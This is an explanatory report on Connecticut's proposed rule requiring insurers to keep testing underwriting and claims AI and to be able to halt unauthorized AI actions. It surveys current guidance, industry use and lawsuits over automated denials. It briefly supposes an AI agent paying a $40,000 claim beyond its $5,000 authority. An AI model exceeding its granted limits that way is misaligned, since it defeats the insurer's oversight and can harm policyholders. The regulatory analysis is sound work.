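# Connecticut's proposal for ongoing testing of insurers' AI

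## What Connecticut proposed and the rules it would add to

In early December 2026, Connecticut proposed requiring insurers to conduct ongoing tests of the artificial intelligence (AI) they use in underwriting and claims, and to have some means of halting an AI system's unauthorized actions. Underwriting is deciding whether to insure an applicant and on what terms, including the price. When a policyholder files a claim, the insurer investigates the loss, puts a value on it, and pays or refuses.

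Little about the proposal is public so far. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported those two points in the trade outlet Insurance Business on 4 December. Rodriguez filed the story under the Connecticut Insurance Department (the Department), the state agency that licenses and supervises insurers, so the Department is probably the proposal's author. The text was not available as of 5 December 2026, so the proposal's legal form, exact wording, any public comment period and any effective date are unknown. The proposal seems to be recent, since none of the two dozen *Press Releases* the Department issued in 2026 up to 12 November announces anything on insurers' AI.

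The proposal is separate from two other Connecticut measures of the same autumn. One is a general AI law, the Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act, which was due to take effect around 1 October. Cueto (2026), in *AI law is live in nine days*, urged insurance brokers to talk to their Connecticut clients before then. The other is a set of rules on AI in state employees' health plans, which the state announced on 16 September (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*). Those plans have more than 270,000 members (Udoma, 2026, *CT regulates the use of AI in state health plans*). The state is setting those rules as an employer that sponsors coverage, whereas it made the December proposal as the supervisor of companies that sell insurance to the public.

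### How a state regulates insurance

American insurance law is mostly state law. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 leaves the regulation of insurance to the states except where Congress has chosen to step in. Josh Hershman, who heads the Department as Connecticut's insurance commissioner, listed the exceptions in a July 2026 podcast episode, *Break Some Dishes* (2026), from Zinnia, which sells software to life insurers. They include terrorism and flood insurance, Medicare and Medicaid, and much of the health coverage that employers provide. To sell most other kinds of insurance in Connecticut, a company needs a license from the Department, which also oversees its conduct in the state. The Department reviews the rates insurers want to charge, handles consumers' complaints, and uses market conduct examinations to inspect how companies treat applicants and policyholders. In September 2026, for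 instance, it cut the rate increases that health insurers had requested for 2027. It reported recovering more than $6.4 million for consumers through complaints and other assistance in the 2026 fiscal year.

A state can place a duty on insurers by statute, by regulation or, more loosely, by bulletin, and the choice strongly affects how binding the proposal will be.

The legislature passes statutes, but an agency may propose what goes in them. ResourcePro's *Connecticut’s 2026 Insurance Statute Updates* describes a law made up of the Department's own recommendations. Among other things, the law lets the Department serve legal papers by e-mail and extends guaranty-fund protection, which pays claims when an insurer fails, to cybersecurity insurance. The law, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-69* (2026), contains 53 pages of amendments to the state's general statutes, some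 of which have been in effect since 1 October 2026.

An agency issues regulations under powers that a statute gives it. In Connecticut, the agency must publish its draft and take public comments, and a committee of legislators must approve the final version. The regulation then binds insurers much as a statute does.

A bulletin has less legal force than a statute or regulation. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Insurance Bulletins* describes bulletins as documents that "help clarify certain laws or issues." Day Pitney's *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024) explains that the AI bulletin tells insurers how the Department intends to apply its existing powers, without creating any new law or regulation. An insurer therefore does not break the law merely by ignoring a bulletin. The Department would have to find a breach of an underlying statute or regulation.

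A bulletin has less legal force than a regulation or statute, but the commissioner can issue one quickly because it doesn't need the legislature. The Connecticut Insurance Department issued its Bulletin MC-24, on mental health coverage, in August 2020, then repealed and replaced it in November 2021 and again in August 2025. It could revise its guidance on AI the same way. If the December proposal is a draft bulletin, it could be in place quickly, but it would add nothing to insurers' legal duties beyond the Department's reading of existing law. If it is a draft regulation or a bill, it will take longer, but it would create a duty that the Department could enforce directly. The word "proposes" in Rodriguez's headline fits any of these. The Department's *Proposed Regulations* listed nothing pending in January 2026, but that was eleven months before the proposal, so it doesn't show which form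 the proposal takes.

State regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts common texts for them to adopt but makes no law itself. Hershman suggested that it acts slowly, noting that 56 jurisdictions have to "come to the table and agree to anything." An NAIC text can be a model act, which each state's legislature has to pass, or a model bulletin, which a commissioner can issue directly. Hershman's example of a model act was on cybersecurity. New York wrote its own rules around 2017, the NAIC developed a model from them, and Connecticut adopted its version in 2019. For AI, the NAIC chose a model bulletin.

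### From big data to AI

The Connecticut Insurance Department's interest in AI grew out of its work on "big data", the large and varied data sets from which companies build models of risk. By 2021 it was looking into insurers' use of this data because it was worried about discrimination. In May 2021, Andrew Mais, then the commissioner, announced in *CT Insurance Department Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Use in Insurance* (2021) that the agency was reviewing insurers' practices and that there was "a great deal of work to do."

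A notice to insurers followed on 20 April 2022. It required them to certify each year that they would hand over, on request, "all data used to build models or algorithms", as Day Pitney quotes it. A model's training data can be worth more to a company than the model, and a regulator who holds the data can in principle rebuild the model and check it independently.

Connecticut had already adopted a related requirement for its own AI systems more than three years before the December proposal on insurers. Public Act 23-16, signed in June 2023, requires the Department of Administrative Services to make an annual list of the AI systems that state agencies use and to assess on an ongoing basis whether those systems lead to unlawful discrimination, according to Law360's *What New Conn. Insurance Bulletin Means For Data And AI* (2024).

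The NAIC unanimously adopted its model bulletin on AI on 4 December 2023, according to JD Supra's *States Continue to Develop Law and Guidance in This Area*. Connecticut adopted it on 26 February 2024, when Mais signed Bulletin MC-25, the Connecticut Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024). MC-25 replaced the 2022 notice and is still the fullest account of what the state expects. In its release on the bulletin, the Department described Connecticut as one of the first states to act (Connecticut Insurance Department, 2024). The dates in NAIC (2026), a list of adoptions, support this, since only Alaska, New Hampshire and Nevada were earlier. By 1 May 2026 the list had grown to 24 states and the District of Columbia, while four other states, including Colorado and New York, were using their own insurance rules or guidance.

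Most of Bulletin MC-25 is the NAIC's wording with Connecticut's statutes filled in. The main local addition is an annual certification. Day Pitney noticed that the 2022 certificate was about data, while the new one is about whether the insurer has a program for governing its AI and doesn't mention the underlying data. Its lawyers wondered whether the Department was taking a softer line. The new certificate is plainly softer on data, but the bulletin says the Department may still request information in an examination about the source, provenance and quality of the data behind any given model, along with "any other information or documentation deemed relevant by the Department." An insurer would therefore be unwise to assume that the Department won't examine its data.

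### What Bulletin MC-25 expects of insurers

The ten-page bulletin addresses every insurer licensed in Connecticut. Its premise is that existing law applies to a decision regardless of who or what makes it. The Connecticut Unfair Insurance Practices Act prohibits unfair and deceptive practices and sets standards for investigating and settling claims. The rating laws forbid premiums that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, however the insurer set them. All insurance treats people differently according to risk, so a driver with three accidents pays more than a driver with none. Discrimination is unfair when it treats people differently on a prohibited ground, or without a difference in risk that justifies it.

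The bulletin applies to "AI Systems", which it defines broadly as machine-based systems that can "generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations, content" or other output that influences decisions, and that operate with some degree of autonomy. The definition covers a statistical model that scores applicants for car insurance, a chatbot that drafts letters to claimants, and an AI agent, which carries out a task by taking actions in other software, such as issuing a payment. The bulletin separately defines generative AI, which produces text, images and similar content, and a "Predictive Model", which finds patterns in past data to predict outcomes. Several of the detailed guidelines mention only predictive models. This reflects the period in which the NAIC drafted them, when the typical AI in an insurance company was a scoring model.

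The bulletin also defines an "Adverse Consumer Outcome", a term the rest of the document relies on, as a decision that hurts a consumer in a way that violates the standards the Department enforces. Suppose a policy excludes flood damage and the insurer's software rejects a claim for a flooded basement. The rejection hurts the policyholder but is lawful, so it is not an Adverse Consumer Outcome. It would be one if the policy covered the basement and the software rejected the claim without anyone investigating it. A related term, "Degree of Potential Harm to Consumers", refers to how severely an unlawful practice would affect consumers.

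The bulletin's central expectation is that every insurer, whether it builds or buys its AI systems, should have a written program for using AI responsibly, called an AIS Program. The program should cover governance, risk controls and internal audit, and senior managers who answer to the board should be responsible for it. An insurer may make it part of its existing risk management or use a published framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The program should cover the whole insurance business, from product design and marketing through underwriting and pricing to claims and fraud detection. It should also provide for telling affected consumers that AI is in use, with as much further information as suits their stage in the insurance process.

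How much of this an insurer has to do depends on what is at stake. Guideline 1.4 ties the controls on each use of AI to the potential harm to consumers, and the bulletin gives five things to consider:

- the nature of the decisions
- the type and degree of potential harm
- how far humans take part in the final decision
- how well the insurer can explain the outcome to the person affected
- how much the insurer relies on outside data and systems

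A program that recommends denying disability claims, with a hurried employee approving its recommendations, would need much more oversight than one that sorts incoming mail.

Proportionality is sensible, and Hershman favors much the same approach. In the Zinnia interview he wanted companies to experiment freely, or "break dishes," with internal tools like billing and letter writing, and to proceed, but carefully, where AI approves or denies a claim. The weakness is that, under the bulletin, controls should match "the Insurer's own assessment" of the risk. The company with the most to gain from light controls initially decides how light they can be, and the Department sees that judgment only when it asks.

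### Monitoring, testing and stopping in the current guidance

Three of the numbered guidelines bear directly on the December proposal.

Guideline 1.7 lists the phases of a system's life that the AIS Program should address, from design to "on-going monitoring, updating and retirement." Connecticut therefore already expects insurers to monitor AI after they start using it. The guideline does not specify how often they should do so, what they should measure, or what they should do if they find a problem. Guideline 2.4 is slightly more specific about predictive models. It says insurers should describe the methods they use to detect and address errors, performance problems, outliers and unfair discrimination, but it lets them choose those methods.

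Guideline 3.4 calls for "validating, testing, and retesting as necessary to assess the generalization" of a system's outputs "upon implementation." Generalization means whether a model works on cases other than those it learned from. A model trained on ten years of kitchen fires may predict those fires very well but next year's badly. The guideline suggests that the insurer could compare the model's performance on held-back data during development with its performance on real data after launch, or compare its outputs with the judgment of experts, and it allows other methods.

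Most of the ambiguity in that guideline comes from two phrases. "Upon implementation" could mean at launch or from launch onward. The first suggested method supports the second reading because it needs data from after the launch, but a single comparison a month later would satisfy it. The guideline is also unclear about who decides what "as necessary" requires. In practice the insurer decides, at least until an examiner reviews the decision.

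The bulletin recognizes the main reason for testing more than once, which is model drift. It defines drift as the decay of a model's performance over time as the data it receives come to differ from the data that trained it. Guideline 3.3 includes drift among the assessments an insurer should address in managing its predictive models, and the Department may ask for records of "validation, testing, and auditing, including evaluation of Model Drift." An insurer that had never looked for drift would have no such evaluation to hand over, so the prospect of an awkward examination puts real, though indirect, pressure on insurers to test.

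Guideline 3.1 covers identifying "constraints and controls on automation and design" to keep what a system may do in balance with the risk. For example, an insurer might decide that its software can approve small claims for damaged windshields but must refer injury claims to a person.

In its ten-page bulletin, the Department does not ask for a means to halt, suspend or override an AI system. The word "unauthorized" appears twice, both times about access to an insurer's predictive models as part of protecting non-public information. Those passages address the danger of an intruder getting at the model, whereas the December proposal addresses the danger that the model, or an agent built on it, will do something nobody allowed.

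Some of the existing guidelines come close to covering a halt mechanism. Guideline 1.7 includes "retirement" in a system's life cycle, and a company that retires a system must be able to turn it off, but a planned retirement over a quarter differs from stopping a payment run immediately. The governance guidelines mention escalation protocols and chains of command, which would help settle who may order a halt. A lawyer for the Department could also argue, perhaps correctly, that a halt mechanism is one of the "controls on automation" in guideline 3.1. But an insurer could meet the literal wording of that guideline by documenting its spending limits and approval rules, even if it had no way to stop a system in the middle of a task.

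All of this is guidance. The Department closes the bulletin by saying that its goal "is not to prescribe specific practices", and insurers may show compliance with the law by means other than those the bulletin describes.

### The annual certification

The certification is the only specific task that Bulletin MC-25 words as a requirement. It applies only to domestic insurers, meaning companies organized under Connecticut law. An out-of-state company that sells policies in Connecticut is subject to the bulletin's expectations but files no certificate. This limit leaves a smaller gap in Connecticut than it would in most places because so much of the industry is legally based there. Hershman named The Hartford, Travelers, United and Cigna. The first certificates were due by 1 September 2024, with another due each year after that, so insurers should have filed three by now.

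The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* is a one-page form. An officer of the company confirms having reviewed the bulletin, then ticks a box to state either that the insurer uses no AI systems covered by the bulletin or that its use is "substantially consistent" with the guidance. In the second case, the officer picks one of three grounds: the insurer has an AIS Program in place, it is establishing one, or it can demonstrate compliance by alternative means, with an explanation attached. The insurer also agrees to supply information on request and to keep supporting records for "a commercially reasonable period of time."

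The certificate does very little to check whether an insurer's AI works. The officer reports no test results and need not state that anyone ran a test. The form sets no time limit on the second ground, so a company could tick "currently establishing" in 2024, 2025 and 2026 without any apparent contradiction. But a named officer has to sign a statement about AI every year, and people tend to ask questions before they sign things. The certificate also gives the Department a rough record of which domestic insurers use AI and which have set up governance for it.

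### A commissioner's trouble with the word "testing"

Mais retired at the end of November 2025, a week after the Office of Governor Ned Lamont announced his retirement and the governor's choice of Hershman to succeed him (*Governor Lamont Announces Insurance Commissioner Andrew Mais Retiring From State Service*, 2025). The state senate confirmed Hershman in April 2026. He had been the Department's deputy commissioner and then chief executive of a life insurance company, so he had dealt with these rules, or similar ones, as both a regulator and an insurance executive.

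By July he was openly dissatisfied with the model bulletin's wording on testing. "It just says testing," he told Zinnia, and he thought the word had left much of the industry unsure what regulators wanted. When someone at a company wants to try an AI system, he said, the lawyers and government-relations staff advise holding off because they can't tell what the regulator will look for. He wanted regulators to state specifically what they mean by testing, and he expected that to happen soon. He also expected the general approach, which sets principles and leaves methods to insurers, to stay the same in the short term.

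The complaint is a little unfair, since guideline 3.4 does offer two methods, but neither includes a numerical threshold. If an insurer compares its model's error rate before and after launch and finds a rise of two percentage points, it can't tell from the bulletin whether that is too much.

Hershman also sketched a possible testing regime. He called three or four of Connecticut's insurance statutes "sort of binary", meaning that an insurer has either broken them or not. They cover, for example, unfair claims handling and illegal discrimination in underwriting. Testing could use statistical methods to look for signs that an insurer's models breach one of these laws. He added that an anomaly would not itself prove a violation, but would lead the Department to ask for the business justification.

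These remarks are the best available clue to where the proposal came from, and they show an ambiguity in it. Hershman meant testing whether a model's decisions break an insurance statute. An engineer who hears "ongoing testing" will think first of performance, such as whether the model still predicts what it predicted last year. A system can pass either test and fail the other. For example, a claims model may treat every group of policyholders equally but be wrong about all of them, or it may be very accurate overall while systematically underpaying one group. The wording will determine whether the proposal calls for legal testing, performance testing or both.

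Hershman presented clearer testing rules, which usually look like a burden on industry, as a way to get insurers to use more AI sooner by removing their excuse for waiting. A software vendor's podcast is a friendly place to make that argument, but he made similar points about his own agency, where he described himself as "all in" on AI. He did not mention halting an AI system's actions in the interview, and that half of the proposal has no apparent precedent in the Department's earlier statements.

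### The proposal beside the current guidance

| Point | Bulletin MC-25 | The proposal, as Rodriguez reported it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business covered | The whole insurance life cycle, from product design to fraud detection | Underwriting and claims |
| Checks on AI in use | "On-going monitoring" (1.7); retesting "as necessary" (3.4) | Ongoing testing |
| Stopping an AI system | No provision; controls on automation (3.1) come nearest | Insurers would need mechanisms to halt unauthorized actions |
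| Meaning of "unauthorized" | Access to an insurer's predictive models | Actions by AI |
| Standing | Guidance on existing law, in force since February 2024 | Proposed |

The proposal looks narrower in the business it covers. Its headline doesn't mention marketing, where an insurer can pass over whole neighborhoods without refusing anybody, or fraud detection, where a wrong flag can delay an honest claim for months. It is less clear whether the proposal covers pricing. Insurers often use the same model for underwriting and pricing, and the bulletin lists the two side by side. A rule on testing "underwriting" AI would almost have to cover the part of that model that sets the premium, unless the drafters deliberately excluded it.

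On testing, the difference between the two columns could be small. A careful insurer that monitors its models under guideline 1.7 and retests them whenever the monitoring shows a change is arguably already doing ongoing testing. The proposal would matter for an insurer that tested once, at launch, and hasn't found it necessary to test since. "As necessary" left that decision to the insurer, and "ongoing" would take away some of that discretion. How much depends on how often the insurer would have to test, and "ongoing" could mean anything from a yearly review to an automatic check every night.

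The halt is the larger addition because it introduces the idea of an AI system's authority, which the current guidance lacks. The standard throughout Bulletin MC-25 is unlawful harm to consumers. An AI system can exceed its authority without causing such harm. For example, an insurer might allow an AI agent to pay claims of up to $5,000. If the agent receives a valid claim for $40,000 and pays it in full, there is no Adverse Consumer Outcome and the Department has no violation to pursue. But the agent has still exceeded its authority, and the next claim it pays that way may not be valid.

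## How insurers use AI on applications and claims, and the harms on record

In claims handling and fraud detection, insurers use AI more often to inform an employee's decision than to replace the employee, according to surveys of four kinds of insurer reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026). But a system that only informs a decision can still determine the outcome, and the best-known complaints about AI in insurance concern software that the companies say never made the decision.

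### One application

A family in New Haven applying online for home insurance might enter its address, the age of its roof and any past claims. The insurer may use software to check those answers against property records and aerial photographs, and may find that a roof the family described as five years old looks closer to twenty.

A predictive model then estimates what the house is likely to cost the insurer. A common method multiplies the chance of a claim by its likely size. If similar houses have a 4% chance of a claim each year, and the average claim is $15,000, the expected cost is $600 a year. The insurer adds its expenses and a margin to reach a premium. If the expected cost is above a limit set by people at the company, the insurer declines the application or sends it to an underwriter. Either the model's estimate or the limit could be wrong.

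An insurer might also use a language model, which learns to read and write from very large amounts of text, to summarize a home inspector's report for the underwriter or draft the letter that turns the family down. The model's mistakes are harder to spot than a bad score. If the summary omits that the family replaced the roof in March, even a careful underwriter will base the decision on the wrong facts.

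An AI agent could run the whole sequence. It could order the inspection, e-mail the family for a missing document, and issue the policy.

### One claim

Two winters later a pipe bursts and the family calls the insurer. A language model can transcribe the call and open the file. A predictive model can then estimate the claim's likely cost and score it for signs of fraud. A claim with a low fraud score may be processed faster, while one with a high score goes to an investigator. Another model can estimate the damage from photographs, and an adjuster, the employee who investigates and values claims, can use that estimate when setting the payment. If the plumber who fitted the pipe was at fault, the insurer may try to recover its money from the plumber, a process called subrogation. An AI agent could check the policy, request the repair invoice and send the payment.

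Insurers' fraud scores deserve more attention than they usually get. A family with a high score can wait weeks for payment and have to find receipts for its carpets, while its neighbors have already been paid. This harm is easy to miss in a list of an insurer's uses of AI because a high score doesn't by itself lead to a denial.

Health insurers often require prior authorization, meaning that a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment. They may also review the bill afterward. At both points, they may ask whether the care is medically necessary, which depends heavily on the individual patient. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes growing use of AI throughout this process. Aetna has announced the second generation of an "agentic claims advisor platform" and credits it with cutting claims processing time by more than 20%. The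 word "advisor" suggests that an employee still makes the final decision, but the time saved doesn't show how closely that employee reviews each claim.

### How many insurers use AI

The NAIC surveyed car, home, life and health insurers separately between 2021 and 2025, and Connecticut took part in all four surveys. The percentages below, from Cole and colleagues' compilation, cover insurers that were using AI, planning to use it or exploring it.

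| Type of insurer | Year | Insurers surveyed | Any use | Underwriting | Claims | Fraud detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 2021 | 193 | 88% | 31% | 80% | 58% |
| Home | 2023 | 194 | 70% | 62% | 60% | 55% |
| Life | 2023 | 161 | 58% | 75% | No figure | No figure |
| Health | 2025 | 93 | 84% | No figure | 54% | 65% |

These numbers make AI look more established than it was, because an insurer with only a prototype counts the same as one that runs every claim through a model. Among car insurers, 80% reported using AI in claims or being interested in doing so, but the most common use, giving adjusters information, was running at just under half of them. Among home insurers, the leading use in claims was subrogation. Almost 23% had AI in operation for it, nearly 10% had a prototype and about 6% were researching one.

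The counts in the life insurance row are also inconsistent. Only 94 of the 161 companies reported any use of AI or interest in it, yet 121 reported it in underwriting and 128 in marketing. At least one of those counts must be wrong or measure something else, so the 75% figure is a weak basis for any claim about life underwriting.

The surveys' age is a bigger problem. The car insurance survey came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so it is of almost no use for judging how car insurers use language models today. The surveys also left out most small companies. The car survey, for example, covered only insurers with more than $75 million in premiums. Cole and colleagues propose that insurers answer a few questions on AI in the annual statements they already file with regulators. That would cost little and give Connecticut a new figure every year.

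In the surveys, car insurers said they were using or planning to use AI to set rating classes, which group customers by risk, and to automate approvals and denials. Life insurers were also automating approvals and denials or planning to, and they wanted to issue policies faster. Among health insurers, 62% reported using or considering AI for approvals in prior authorization, and 60% for utilization management, the wider work of reviewing whether patients' care is necessary. Their main stated aims in utilization management were better health and fewer returns to hospital.

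Companies that did not use AI mostly said they saw no business reason for it. Among life insurers, 48 of the 67 non-users gave that answer. Some home insurers said they were waiting for guidance from regulators. This slightly supports Hershman's view that vague rules hold companies back, although it was far from the only reason they gave.

### Decisions that AI makes and decisions that it supports

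An AI system makes a decision when its output takes effect without a person judging the case. If a person judges the case and treats the output as one piece of evidence, the system supports the decision. To judge a case, a person needs the relevant facts, enough time to consider them, and the authority to disagree with the software, and a signature doesn't prove that the signer had any of these.

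Connecticut's current guidance covers both decisions made by AI and decisions AI only supports. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Bulletin MC 25* refers to AI used "to support actions and decisions that affect consumers." But human involvement is one of the bulletin's five considerations in setting controls, so a company can justify lighter controls by describing its system as support. Whether that description is accurate depends on how its employees use the system in practice.

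If a clerk receives an AI risk score with each application and declines every applicant who scores above 80, the AI is making the decision, even if the insurer's procedures assign it to the clerk. Every applicant would get the same answer if the insurer removed the clerk and let the software send the letters.

When a clerk agrees with the software 99% of the time, the clerk may be rubber-stamping the scores, or the scores may be good. Counting disagreements can't show which. The insurer could learn more by adding files with deliberately wrong scores to the clerk's queue and counting how many the clerk catches, since a clerk who catches none isn't reviewing the scores.

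Unlike the clerk, a doctor who signs a denial in a few seconds has medical training and clear authority to disagree, but hasn't had time to open the patient's record and read it. In effect, whatever picked out the claim for denial has made the decision. A glance is enough for some claims, such as a second bill for the same X-ray, but these need no medical judgment, so a doctor's signature adds little.

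When a claim is approved automatically, no person reviews it and the software alone makes the decision. This is usually the least worrying kind of AI decision for customers, who get what they asked for, but it becomes worrying when the approval is partial. Software that "approves" a $9,000 repair at $6,000 has denied a third of the claim, and an insurer that counts it as an approval will underestimate how much its AI refuses. Wrongful approvals also cost money, which other policyholders eventually pay through their premiums.

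California has written this difference between approvals and denials into law. As Cole and colleagues describe it, the Physicians Make Decisions Act of 2024 requires a physician or another qualified health professional to review a case when an insurer denies, delays or changes care on grounds of medical necessity. Requiring human review when the patient stands to lose something seems right, but the law leaves open how thorough the review has to be.

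### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The best-known example of doctors rushing their reviews comes from Cigna, a large insurer based in Connecticut. In 2023 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. If the doctors had spent five minutes on each claim, they would have needed 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for the two months. That saving is large enough to explain why a company would want such a system, but doctors working at that speed could not have properly read the files.

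Cigna's PxDx software, short for "procedure to diagnosis," checked whether the diagnosis code on a claim was on the list of those for which Cigna would pay for the test or treatment. If it wasn't, the claim went into a batch for a doctor to sign. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing off on 50 claims took about ten seconds.

News reports have often called Cigna's PxDx system AI. Villalonga-Vivoni (2025), in *CT senator wants to restrict insurance companies from using AI*, wrote of "AI-guided algorithms" in Cigna's prior authorization process. Both "AI-guided" and "prior authorization" are doubtful here. As ProPublica described it, PxDx matched codes against a list, a simple rule that involves no learning from data. It also worked on bills for care patients had already received, whereas prior authorization comes before care.

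Cigna said in its defense that PxDx was a sorting tool for common, low-cost procedures, that it didn't use AI, and that it couldn't deny anyone care because the review took place after treatment. The company appears to be right about the technology. Its point about timing is weaker, because patients may have to pay for a test themselves if their insurer refuses to.

If PxDx was only a list, the most widely cited scandal about AI in insurance probably involved no AI. The harm came from the missing review and would have been the same whether a neural network or a spreadsheet had picked out the claims. If Connecticut's proposal defines AI narrowly, an insurer could replace a model with a long list of rules, keep approving claim decisions in 1.2 seconds each, and have no AI to test under the proposal.

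In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in federal court in California, alleging that it used an algorithm to reject insurance claims without the individual physician review it owed them (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In March 2025, the judge dismissed parts of the lawsuit and let the rest proceed. The judge decided only that the remaining allegations, if true, could amount to a breach of the law, and made no finding on how Cigna's doctors had handled claims.

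### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The main suit against UnitedHealth, the country's largest health insurer, involves a predictive model called nH Predict. It compares a patient with a large database of earlier patients to estimate how long the patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation center after leaving the hospital. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth owns, used it for people in Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run alternative to the federal government's own health insurance for older people.

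The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They alleged that the company cut off payment for care when the predicted number of days ran out, even when the patients' own doctors said they needed to stay. They also alleged that managers pressed employees to keep patients' stays close to the prediction. If that is true, those employees, like the clerk with the risk score, had little freedom to disagree with the prediction, even though they had the patient's file and perhaps the time to read it.

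UnitedHealth replied that it doesn't use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It described the tool as a guide that helps families and caregivers plan what a patient will need, and said it bases coverage on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. The main factual dispute is therefore whether the model made decisions or supported them. Records of how often employees departed from the prediction, and what happened to them when they did, could come close to settling this, though the software's name and design can't.

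In the complaint, the plaintiffs allege an error rate of 90%, based on their claim that more than nine in ten of the denials patients appealed were reversed. They also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information on the other 9,980. The true error rate could be far below 90%, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. It could also be high, since very sick people often lack the strength to fight an insurer. Paul Kidwell of the Connecticut Hospital Association similarly told Villalonga-Vivoni that most denials are ultimately overturned when hospitals and doctors contest them, but that also leaves out the denials nobody contests.

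Measuring how often such a system is wrong would require a sample of all denials, including those that nobody appealed. Insurers hold that information and have little reason to publish it. The National Health Law Program (2024), an advocacy group, has called for ways to make data on these reviews public so that researchers can use it. Ziegler (2026), in *AI-Generated Denials*, argues that AI has made Medicare Advantage insurers' decisions less accurate and more opaque, and that the government must demand more information from them. The opacity is easier to establish, and it makes the inaccuracy hard to measure.

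In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The contract claim rests on plan documents in which the company told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. An insurer that promises a human decision can therefore face a claim for failing to provide one, even without a law on AI. As in the Cigna case, the judge had not yet decided whether the allegations were true.

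Neither of these disputes falls clearly under Connecticut's authority because of the federal exceptions for Medicare and much employer coverage. A state testing rule would not apply to nH Predict as the lawsuit describes its use.

### State Farm and the slower claim

States have much clearer authority over home insurance, where the leading case is *Huskey v. State Farm*. Black homeowners in Illinois sued the company in federal court in December 2022 over its handling of claims. According to Cole and colleagues, the plaintiffs compared their experience with that of a white neighbor who had similar roof damage but went through a significantly different process. They say the algorithms State Farm uses to sort claims and detect fraud led to racial disparities, but they don't allege that anyone at the company intended to discriminate.

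The harm in this case is mostly delay and extra paperwork, the same burdens that a high fraud score would place on the New Haven family. State Farm asked the court to dismiss the suit, and in September 2023 the judge dismissed part of it but let a Fair Housing Act claim go forward. The plaintiffs had supported their complaint with a survey of about 800 homeowners. The survey is evidence of different treatment, but it doesn't establish which software, if any, caused it. Outsiders can't run the same claim through State Farm's models twice with only the customer's race changed.

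### Human review in Connecticut

Connecticut's health insurers say they already keep people in charge. Susan Halpin, who directs the Connecticut Association of Health Plans, told Villalonga-Vivoni in 2025 that health decisions remain in the "domain of humans" and that every insurer relies on a "Human-in-the-Loop" for critical decisions. She pointed out that insurers must also follow the state's unfair practices law and the Department's AI bulletin.

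The statement could be true and still offer patients little protection. Cigna had doctors review claims, but they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each one. Halpin also listed claims adjudication, the process of deciding whether and how much to pay, among the "administrative uses" of AI. If adjudication is administrative, an insurer could automate a refusal to pay without counting it as a critical decision.

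Halpin was responding to a bill from State Senator Saud Anwar that would have prohibited health insurers from using AI to determine patient care. Anwar, a lung specialist, cited the Cigna investigation as his reason for proposing it. He told Villalonga-Vivoni that patients deserve "a human being on the other side" and that the algorithms are basically trained to deny care. The bill went to the legislature's Insurance and Real Estate Committee in late January 2025, and Anwar expected the industry to resist it.

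The ban's weak point was the ambiguous word "determine." If it covers only decisions that nobody signs, Halpin's members could say that they already complied, and the law would change nothing. If it also covers decisions in which a reviewer routinely follows the AI's recommendation, the ban would reach much further, but the state would need evidence of reviewers' habits to enforce it. A complete ban could also have stopped quick automatic approvals, which patients and doctors tend to like. California's approach allows them because it requires a person only when the decision is unfavorable.

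In early May 2026, the legislature gave final approval to a general AI bill, which lawmakers said would protect children and consumers without stifling the industry (Keating, 2026, *CT adding artificial intelligence regulations*). The bill evidently did not settle how AI may be used in health coverage. Golvala reported that in September, when the state comptroller, Sean Scanlon, announced rules on AI for state employees' health plans, he asked legislators to enact similar rules for every health plan the state regulates.

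Scanlon's rules govern how health insurance companies use AI in two plans, the State Employee Health Plan and the Partnership Plan, which covers municipal workers. In practice, the rules apply mainly to Anthem. The Connecticut Office of the State Comptroller's *Comptroller Sean Scanlon, Anthem, and Quantum Health Announce Continued Partnership* (February 2026) stated that Anthem would keep processing the plans' medical claims and again run their utilization management. The same company will judge whether care is necessary and handle the bills for it. As Anthem's customer, the state is in a strong position to ask for records of both.

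How much the rules protect members will depend on what they require of Anthem's reviewers. Requiring a clinician to sign every denial would not be enough, because Cigna's process already included that step. A stronger rule would require reviewers to open the patient's record and write down a reason specific to that patient, and would let them overrule the software without penalty. Anthem could then report how long its reviewers spend on each denial and how often they disagree with the software, and the comptroller could check a sample of the files.

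## Testing whether a system still works after it is put to use

A sample of files shows only how well a system worked during the months the files came from. A test before launch shows only how the software handles past cases, and later cases may be different.

The company that insures the New Haven family, for example, may have trained its pricing model on ten years of its own customers. If it starts selling through a comparison website, it may attract owners of much older houses, which were rare in the training data. The vendor of its aerial-photograph software may release a version that gives roofs lower ratings. The insurer may also cap water damage at $10,000 in its new policies, while its claims model still bases its payment estimates on old policies without the cap.

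Employees also change how they work. An adjuster who checks every photo-based estimate in the first month may check one in twenty a year later, having found that the estimates are usually right. The insurer's test results then no longer show how it handles claims, because it tested the software with an adjuster who checked more carefully.

These changes can happen without producing an error message. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and described "silent failures", in which a system keeps running and its answers look valid but get worse. Ordinary checks on speed and downtime miss these failures.

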